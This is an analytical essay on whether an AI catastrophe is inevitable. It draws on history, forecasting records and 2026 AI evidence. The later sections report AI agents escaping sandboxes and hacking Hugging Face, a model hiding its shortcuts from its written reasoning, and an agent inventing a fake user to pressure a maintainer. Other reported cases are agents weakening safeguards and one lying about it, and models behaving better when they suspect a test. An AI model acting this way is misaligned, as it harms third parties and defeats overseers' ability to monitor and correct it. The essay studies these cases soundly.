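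Historians who claim that an outcome was like the marble in the bowl usually rely on a second-order counterfactual, the claim that history would soon have returned to the same result even if an earlier event had gone differently. When Lebow suggested that there might have been no world war without the 1914 murders in Sarajevo, colleagues often told him that Europe was close to war and something else would have started it.

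He disagrees, because he thinks the war needed three largely separate developments, in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg, to coincide. If the changes of mind in Vienna and Berlin had come even two years earlier or later, Austria might not have been so set on destroying Serbia, or Germany might not have encouraged it. He gives Europe at least an even chance of another decade of peace without the assassinations. That is an informed guess, but he raises a question his colleagues left out, which is what would have kept Europe ready for war until the next provocation.

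Lebow also argues that if the great events of the twentieth century had been inevitable, scholars and politicians should have seen them coming, at least in outline. Yet hardly anyone foresaw the Cold War or how it would end. This objection is weaker, since a bridge with a hidden crack may be bound to collapse even if no inspector has noticed the crack. It would count only mildly against Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they do see the disaster coming, although many other people who have looked at the same evidence do not.

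Lebow and a colleague interviewed American, Soviet and European officials who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all of them thought it had to end when and how it did. But they also insisted that the agreements they had worked on could easily have failed without their own skill and good relations with the other side. When the interviewers pointed out the conflict between these views, the officials struggled to resolve it. They could have done so by explaining what would have ended the Cold War anyway if their agreements had failed.

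### Evidence about a history that happens once

Historians can't rerun 1914 without the assassination, so they ask what would have happened if the assassin had missed. Reiss (2009), in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, traces this method to Max Weber and describes it as a search for "difference makers", the factors that changed the result. Ben-Menahem, in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, considers it indispensable for judging how much each factor mattered. But the answer to a what-if question is only as reliable as our knowledge of how such situations usually develop, so we also need evidence from actual events.

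A society's response to real shocks can help show whether it was bound for a particular end point. The Weimar Republic survived hyperinflation and Hitler's attempted coup in 1923, and was fairly stable for several years afterwards. If it had been tending towards collapse from the start, we would have expected shocks that severe to bring it down. A similar test for AI would be what happens after an interruption. If a leading company stopped work for a year and its rivals simply took its customers and staff, that would support the claim that no single company's restraint makes a difference.

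It also helps to know what would push history back on course. Gravity and the sides of the bowl do this for the marble. In chess, Stockfish corrects its own course by searching for a new way to win whenever its opponent blocks the last one. A superintelligence that wanted to escape human control would do the same, replacing each failed plan with another. This is a good reason to think that the details of such a conflict would hardly affect who won.

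Whether there would be a conflict depends on the aims the AI acquires in training, and here it is much less obvious what would push the result back towards danger whenever developers moved it away. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nearly all aims are dangerous, which means that nearly every starting point leads to the same end. But starting points can still matter, as an ice cube in a freezer stays frozen. The question is whether all the training methods that people could realistically use would lead to dangerous aims.

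Researchers can study this question more directly than historians can study Weimar, because a company can train the same kind of model many times while varying the data, the rewards or the order of training. The case for convergence would be far stronger if very different methods kept producing the same unwanted aims, and weaker if modest changes reliably produced better ones. Experiments on small models would still be useful, even though such models may not behave like a superintelligence.

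### Is the course of technology already fixed?

Marcuse asked who really believed that history runs on rails. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the three founders of Mechanize, come close in *The future of AI is already written*. They write that, to a first approximation, physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They conclude that someone will inevitably build AI that can do every human job, and that the only choice is whether to help or wait for others to do it.

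Their main evidence is that inventors often discover the same thing at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) similarly argued from such cases that if we could replay history, much the same inventions should appear in much the same order.

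These cases are good evidence that one inventor's death would seldom have made much difference, but they don't show that a different society would have invented the same things. Hall and Héroult, for example, drew on the same chemistry and lived in industrial economies with a demand for cheap aluminium. Looking at such cases also risks counting only the successes, because an invention that nobody made leaves no patent dispute behind.

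Societies that had no contact with each other are a better test, and Barnett and colleagues give an example. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Both societies had irrigation, money, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and a monarch.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the list leaves out the differences. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, although handcarts would have been useful. The Romans made durable concrete, but later builders lost the method for nearly two thousand years. He concedes that societies often converge on the same technologies, but not that they always do. Drago has an interest here too, since he co-founded a company and wants the industry to build AI that helps workers keep their jobs, but his examples do not depend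 on that interest.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restrained some technologies. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. They call human cloning an apparent counterexample, but reply that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been possible for only about a generation. Their claim therefore covers only technologies that quickly give whoever adopts them an overwhelming economic or military advantage.

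The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test. Drago complains that it can explain any result, because if people give up a technology, defenders of the claim can always say that the technology's advantage was not decisive. A time limit would help, because a claim that something is "inevitable within ten years" can turn out to be false. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay that rejects the idea that superintelligence must come, points out that almost anything will happen if we wait long enough, and suggests that claims of inevitability specify a number of years.

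The essay also notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted nuclear weapons, and none of them has any today. So even for the technology that best fits Barnett and colleagues' argument, the invention may have been hard to prevent, but the extent of its spread was not fixed. The essay adds that only two companies are really at the frontier of AI, both in the same city, and that they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stay there. Even with Google and perhaps a few others included, governments would have only a short list of companies to regulate.

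The AI researcher Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity's ability to coordinate, though poor now, could change, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its technologies. Popper made a similar point when he described the historicist as someone who "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change". A fair reply is that better coordination would not help if it came after the technology.

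That makes delay much more important than the picture of the stream suggests. If a ban postponed superintelligence by fifty years, Barnett and colleagues could say that they had been right about the end point. But if researchers spent those years learning how to control superintelligence, the delay would have made a difference to the people living with it.

### A fixed technology with an open outcome

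Mechanize thinks history converges, but Ilija Lichkovski, who wrote a reply, thinks it diverges. According to *Human agency at stake*, a response by one of Lichkovski's colleagues, he accepts that determinism is compatible with contingency but holds that a few people and moments have an outsized effect on the rest. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

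The effects of many such moments can add up or cancel out, depending on whether anything pushes possible histories back together. Lichkovski infers that they must add up, driving those histories further and further apart. But a marble in a bowl can take any number of knocks and still end up at the bottom, because the sides of the bowl push it back.

Petrov is better evidence that even if we could be sure which technologies people will invent, we would not know what they will lead to. By 1983 both superpowers had had nuclear missiles for more than twenty years, and perhaps nobody could have prevented their invention. What happened next still depended partly on Petrov's judgement, though his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Lichkovski's example of printing supports the same point. The Chinese had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had far less effect in China, partly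 because printers needed thousands of different characters.

Barnett and colleagues would have to agree. In their essay on Yudkowsky and Soares, published seven weeks after the one on technology, they reject near-certain doom because they expect people to correct AI's faults as they appear. They say OpenAI's models became far more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering one overall solution to alignment.

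The two essays appear to conflict, because people who cannot steer technology seem unlikely to be able to correct it. Mechanize could answer that customers want obedient software, so the incentives that push companies to build AI also push them to make it safe. Development would then converge on a good outcome. But the incentive works only on faults that customers or companies can see, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect convergence on a bad outcome, are worried about faults that a capable AI would hide.

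The word "inevitable" therefore covers two separate claims, that people will build superintelligence and that they will lose control of it if they do. Barnett and colleagues are nearly certain that AI able to do every job is coming, but deny that it will almost surely end in disaster. *On Inevitability* predicts that superintelligence would ruin us, but argues that we can decide not to build it. Anyone who says that loss of control is more than 90 percent likely whatever governments do must be very confident of both claims, since even 95 percent confidence in each gives a combined probability of only just over 90 percent.

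### How hurdles combine

Many arguments about AI have more than two steps, and the result can depend heavily on how the steps are connected. Suppose humanity has to clear five hurdles to keep control of AI, and has a 50 percent chance of clearing each. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing all five is about 3 percent, so losing control would be nearly certain even though failure at any single hurdle is no more likely than success.

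Now suppose that clearing each hurdle depends on a common factor, such as the competence of governments and companies. There is a 20 percent chance that these institutions are competent, in which case the chance of clearing each hurdle is 90 percent. Otherwise it remains 50 percent. Competent institutions would clear all five hurdles 59 percent of the time, which contributes 11.8 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. The case without competent institutions adds 2.5 points, for a total of about 14 percent, more than four times as high as before.

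Some of that increase comes from making the average hurdle easier. Lowering the chance of clearing each hurdle to 40 percent when institutions are not competent removes this effect by bringing the average back to 50 percent. The chance of survival is still about 13 percent. Most of the difference comes from the connection between the hurdles, because success at one now tends to come with success at the others.

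The answer depends mainly on how likely institutions are to be competent. These figures use the original assumption of a 90 percent chance of clearing each hurdle if institutions are competent and a 50 percent chance if they are not.

| Chance that institutions are competent | Chance of clearing all five hurdles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% |

In this model, a forecaster can put the chance of disaster above 90 percent only if she puts the chance of competent institutions below about 12 percent. Adding a sixth or seventh hurdle would change her forecast less than revising that estimate would. Soares made the same point about his own, longer list of hurdles.

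### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, about the same as the chance of getting through six stages at 50 percent each. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky used the article as an example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone makes an event look very unlikely by listing many stages it has to pass through and giving each a moderate probability.

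One success does not prove that 2 percent was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Multiplying probabilities is also a valid method, and the errors lie in the numbers people multiply. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky says the most important error is forgetting that each probability must assume success at all the earlier stages. If Trump had already won the early contests, he would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was imagining in August. In the example of the five hurdles, with a 20 percent chance that institutions are competent, humanity has a 58 percent chance of clearing the first hurdle. If it clears four, it probably has competent institutions, so its chance of clearing the fifth is 79 percent.

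Another error is to avoid high numbers because they sound overconfident. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks this into roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the party convention. Someone who refused on principle to go above 60 percent for either stage would have arrived at 36 percent. People can also easily list a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

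The reverse of this fallacy makes an event look almost certain. The forecaster lists separate routes to the event, any one of which would be enough, rather than stages that must all succeed. If there are twenty-two independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 90 percent. But if the routes share a cause, they will often succeed or fail together, and the total may be much lower. In the extreme case, where all twenty-two happen in the same circumstances, it is still 10 percent. A list of hurdles to survival has the same effect, since failing to clear any one of them is a route to disaster.

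The blogger's list of five chances risks the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares's list of hurdles risks the reverse error, though neither list is wrong just because of its form. A forecaster can check such a list by writing down what would have to happen for the opposite result, estimating the probability of that result, and seeing whether the two probabilities add up to 100 percent.

Multiplying the odds of each step can make every outcome look unlikely, as January 1933 shows. For Hitler to become chancellor as he did, Papen had to seek him out, Hitler had to refuse any lesser post, Papen had to give way to him, Hindenburg had to abandon Schleicher, and Hugenberg had to stop objecting. If each step had even odds, the chance of his appointment was about 3 percent. For the republic to recover, the economy had to improve, the Nazis had to go on losing votes, the democratic parties had to work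 together, the army had to stay loyal, and Hindenburg had to stop governing by decree. The same odds again give about 3 percent. A historian who accepted both estimates would have to give some other outcome, such as a military dictatorship, a 94 percent chance without having argued for it.

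## What AI evidence and forecasts from 2025 and 2026 show

To be nearly certain that people will lose control of AI whatever governments and companies do, a forecaster has to believe three things: that AI systems will become capable of taking control, that developers will not have solved alignment by then, and that nobody will stop or redirect the work in time. If she is 95 percent sure of the first, and of each of the others given those before it, her estimate of the overall risk is 86 percent. To get above 90 percent, she has to be about 97 percent sure of each. Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim depends on only the first two beliefs.

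People can easily treat evidence for one of these beliefs as evidence for all three. If a model does a week's research in an afternoon, that shows it is capable, but not what it would do with power or whether a government would let it keep running.

### How fast capability is growing

The evidence is strongest on capability. From August to October 2026, staff from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite unsure of the figure, and 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic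 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main measure was a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, a rate equal to nearly two years of earlier progress per year. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which implies that Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years of progress per year without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

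The estimate is less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some readers think the redacted evidence makes the case stronger, and it may, but outsiders can't check it and have to trust METR's judgement.

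OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the agents may have improved by more or less than these figures suggest. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

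Another measure is the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, judged by how long the same tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons*, an online discussion of METR's data, notes that this length used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models. This raises yearly growth from about threefold to about tenfold. Popper warned that trends can change when the conditions behind them do, and in this case the trend accelerated.

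This evidence does not show that AI can already improve itself without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and that agents had needed help with over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully autonomous self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

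METR has also become only somewhat more concerned about the danger. In May, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the company's models at the time causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, though it thought Anthropic's evidence for this was inadequate. In November, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

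Someone who sets no deadline could reasonably be almost sure of the first belief. Faster research has a less obvious effect on the second, because it leaves people less time to solve alignment but AI can work on alignment too. OpenAI estimated that the work its researchers put into safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other area it tracked.

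### Better behaviour from more suspicious models

According to a November 2026 article in Help Net Security, Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent. This drop would be surprising if models became less aligned as they became more capable.

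A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

A worst case with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model suspects a test 96 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does, but breaks the rules in 75 percent of the remaining cases. Testers would record misbehaviour in only 3 percent of cases, but the model would break the rules 75 percent of the time once it was doing real work and no longer suspected tests. This is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the two real figures come from different tests and a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it.

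There is some evidence that suspicion does not explain the whole improvement. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, left the sandbox in 3.3 percent of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, even though Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. If suspicion were the main cause of the good behaviour, we would expect Opus to have left noticeably more often. But this comparison is valid only if models state their suspicions, and Google has shown how training can teach a model to leave things out.

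*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest, when it was partly becoming better at hiding what it did. Google found the problem and cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. It could count the unmentioned shortcuts because it had another way to detect them, which it might not have on harder tasks.

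In May 2026 AISI warned that AI would become harder to oversee unless developers acted to prevent this. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Models have also misbehaved outside artificial scenarios. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's own hacking tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. In that test, a Claude agent invented a fake user to pressure a software maintainer. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. According to ABC News, the agents had taken routine instructions as permission,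 and one then falsely denied what it had done.

The OpenAI case comes close to testing Barak's view that present misalignment is bounded against Harms's expectation that AI will seek power. The agents may have weakened the safeguards only because these got in the way of their work, which would fit Barak's account, or they might have done it anyway, which would fit Harms's better. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

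These results show that it is getting harder to know how well aligned models are. They don't show that models are getting less aligned, and on the sandbox test models seem to have improved. A pessimist can fairly say that faults nobody can see are the most dangerous kind, and that Barak's plan to have AI monitor AI needs monitors that work. But not knowing how well aligned models are is a poor reason to be 97 percent sure of anything, and it should make confident optimists less confident too.

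### Three interruptions

On the third belief, that nobody will change course, 2026 provided something new. People stopped important AI work several times.

In the first case, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The analysis argues that the government now has, in practice, a licensing system for advanced AI, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any such system.

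The second pause followed the July incident in which escaped AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The third pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and stopped the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI says it now trains them without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds.

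AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident, and resumed most of its testing after tightening security. One can read all this as proof that AI development can be stopped, despite claims that it can't. A leading company halted training for safety's sake while its rivals carried on, and the US government took a leading American model off the market. A year earlier, someone might have said that neither would ever happen. People noticed that something had gone wrong, stopped, changed their methods and started again, which is how engineers normally make dangerous machines safer.

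The less hopeful reading is that the interruptions were too short to matter. The longest lasted 19 days, while MIRI thinks a safe delay might need to last generations. The June withdrawal affected models that Anthropic had already trained, and withdrawing a model does not by itself stop a company from building the next one. If AI has doubled the pace of research, even a complete 19-day halt would have prevented only about five weeks of progress at the old rate.

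OpenAI published data on how computing power shifts when work on one model is restricted. On 7 August, it found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that fall. This implies that total computing power for the kinds of training OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 percent.

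This is the kind of mechanism that a believer in convergence should look for. OpenAI blocked one path, and most of the computing power moved to another within days. If the same thing happens between companies or countries, one company's restraint will achieve little. However, OpenAI was measuring how much computing power it used, not how fast it was approaching a dangerous system. It was not trying to reduce its total use, and a regulator may want chips to move from the most dangerous model to less dangerous ones.

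Both readings are partly right. The interruptions disprove the claim that nobody will ever stop, but they do not show that people would stop for long enough, or that they would stop before a disaster as well as after an incident. In the two training pauses and in AISI's case, people acted because they had seen something go wrong and had survived it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about an AI that would leave people no chance to see a failure, survive it and respond.

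There are signs that people might accept longer limits. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he hopes the industry will slow down and calls for mandatory safety rules. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 escapes by its agents and is asking a court to order safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's findings as grim and thinks self-improving AI would probably kill everyone, but still writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that "We could stop the labs" and that the labs could choose to stop.

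We cannot judge from a single year how likely that is, but a forecaster who was 97 percent sure in 2025 that nobody would change course should be less sure now.

### What forecasters got wrong about AI

Another way to judge claims of near-certainty is to ask people with good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, did this in a 2022 tournament with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and most of the others experts on particular dangers. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

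In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts whose dates had passed. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to AI advancing at least as fast as it did.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
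| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Other forecasters made the same mistake later. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) predicted that AI would make only very small discoveries in 2026. By July, one of the company's models had already refuted the 80-year-old geometry conjecture that Barak mentions, which was more than a very small discovery. OpenAI did, however, meet its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Mowshowitz mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also thinks that progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, which many readers found absurdly fast.

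So the people who expected rapid progress have predicted AI capabilities more accurately, and someone who gave a low estimate of the danger mainly because she expected slow progress should now raise it. But we can't tell from these errors whether the forecasters were also wrong about alignment. In the 2022 tournament, people who predicted the near future more accurately did not have noticeably different views on the risk of extinction.

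*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) examined why people disagree about the danger. The institute chose 11 people for their concern about AI and 11 sceptics, and they spent weeks reading and arguing. The participants made their forecasts in 2023, so the results are now dated. At the end, the sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group put it at 20 percent. Neither group had changed its estimate much. Even the concerned group's estimate was far below 90 percent.

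The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the worried group a 40 percent chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon powerful AI would come and how quickly society could adapt. If the sceptics relied on having a century to prepare, the progress of 2026 weakens their case.

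The groups also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. The escapes of 2026 are relevant to this question but don't answer it, because escaping a test environment is only part of that ability.

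The institute has since set up a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly puts new questions to more than 300 experts. Its first results, from November 2025, were mostly about AI progress and its effects on society, and they do not give a probability for loss of control. On average, the experts gave a 23 percent chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI shrinks years of research to days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. They gave 28 percent to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. AI progress in mathematics has already gone well beyond the slow scenario in 2026.

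Forecasts can also shift because different people are asked or the question changes. Christiano's 50 percent estimate covers three years of development at full speed, while the 20 percent estimate from 2023 covers everything that might happen up to 2100, including governments stepping in. We cannot conclude from the difference that the risk has risen by 30 percentage points.

### How certainty has fared over longer periods

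Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) followed 284 experts who made forecasts about politics and economics over nearly twenty years. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible or almost impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain or almost certain did not. The experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas, and they did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field.

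If near-certain forecasts about AI are no more accurate than those of Tetlock's experts, a claim of 95 percent should be read as about 75 percent. The correction also applies to the sceptics, whose estimate of 0.12 percent looks very bold given how wrong experts have been about what cannot happen. But Tetlock's experts were predicting elections, wars and economic growth, which had many precedents. Nobody knows whether forecasts about a first superintelligence should be more or less accurate than theirs.

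How well people can forecast depends on the subject. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought likely by the end of the century. Experts who reviewed the list for Richard Albright in 2002 judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts of slow changes in world politics up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

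Long-range forecasting is therefore not hopeless, and a person who has studied computers for decades may well know how they will develop. The nuclear case is more useful for AI because it involved a dangerous technology and governments that could decide against it. But forecasters of superintelligence have no earlier decisions to learn from, while nuclear specialists had decades of them.

*Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can recognise an important event when it happens. The philosopher Arthur Danto had argued in the 1960s that they often cannot, because an event's importance depends on what comes later. The study used nearly two million US State Department cables from the 1970s, and compared how important officials had considered each cable at the time with whether historians later chose it for the government's official record of American foreign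 policy. Most of the cables that had seemed important were not chosen. A computer program that analysed the cables' text did better, but still picked out many more than the historians had.

The study weakens any forecast that relies on having already identified the turning point. It doesn't show that forecasts of an AI takeover are wrong, because it was about recognising important events, not predicting catastrophes. The break-in at Hugging Face, the 19 days in June and the accident in Google's training run all seemed important in 2026. Later historians may trace a loss of control to one of them, or to a decision that nobody outside the company that made it heard about. If people keep control, historians may instead credit the break-in with scaring companies into taking containment seriously.
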